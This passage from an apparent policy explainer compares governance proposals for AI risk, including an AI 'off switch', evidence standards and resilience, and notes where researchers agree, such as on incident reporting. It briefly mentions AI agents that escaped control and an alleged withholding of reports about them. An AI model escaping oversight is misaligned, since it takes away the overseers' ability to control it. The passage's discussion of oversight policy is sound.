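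Triggers can also cause arguments. Mengesha and colleagues note that disputes about where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, have blocked action in climate negotiations. A trigger is also useless if nobody has the power to carry out the response.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They think a halt will eventually be necessary because AI is otherwise likely to cause human extinction, a claim many experts dispute. But they argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to stop. The off switch has its own dangers, since whoever controls it would have great power over the technology. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that harmful values or governments become permanent as medium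 in their preferred scenario.

### How much evidence is enough?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it sets a trigger or passes any other rule. Three groups have set out influential positions.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments that demand too much evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Evidence is easier to collect on harms that have happened before and are easy to measure, and companies control much of the other evidence. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. The argument is strongest for irreversible harm, where conclusive proof might come only from the disaster itself.

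Critics can reply that tobacco and fossil fuels are cases where the warnings proved right, and that other cases, such as the exaggerated fears about deepfakes in the 2024 elections, support patience. An early rule may also be the wrong one. Casper and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they want governments to start with rules that produce information. They list 15 goals for such rules, including incident reporting, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers, and find that all seven jurisdictions they studied could do more.

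In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should be based on evidence, and that governments lacking evidence should change the rules so that companies produce more of it. They recommend encouraging tests before release, requiring more openness about safety practices, monitoring harm after release and giving legal protection to outside researchers who look for flaws.

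One objection is that companies could choose what to reveal, as California alleges OpenAI did about its escaped agents. If the allegation is true, it supports a legal duty to report, but also shows that someone must check the reports. Another problem is that no one has to act on the evidence. In a 2024 proposal, Bommasani and several of the same researchers therefore called for a plan that maps possible findings to policy responses in advance, much like a trigger.

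In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify drastic policies, so governments should prefer measures that help whatever happens, an approach they call resilience. For example, an AI model can't easily distinguish a shop's request for a friendly email from a scammer's, but an email provider can scan for scams however they were written. They are also wary of limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because such limits are hard to enforce and could leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

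Preparations for quantum computers gave governments a head start against cryptographic weaknesses found by AI, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. But resilience can take a decade or more to build, while an AI model's abilities can change greatly between versions. Resilience also helps less against harms that a society can't recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the most extreme of these harms are speculative, and that restrictions meant to prevent them could make other risks worse.

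### Where the three groups agree

All three groups support incident reporting, and each wants legal protection for at least some of the people who find problems, such as whistleblowers or outside researchers. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Narayanan also co-wrote the paper by Bommasani and colleagues. Still, the groups include people who disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is.

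People who disagree about catastrophe can still agree on reporting duties, partly because reporting is a light burden. If a risk turns out to be small, companies will have spent some staff time and regulators will have handled some paperwork. A ban on releasing a model could cost billions and delay useful products, so justifying one requires stronger evidence or a much worse possible harm. A government could therefore close the reporting gaps for escaped agents and near misses now, without first deciding who is right about catastrophe.

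The groups still disagree about rules that would stop a company from training or releasing a model before the model has hurt anyone. Better reporting will narrow this disagreement for frequent harms such as fraud, where a few years of data could show which safeguards work, but it will help much less with rare catastrophes.
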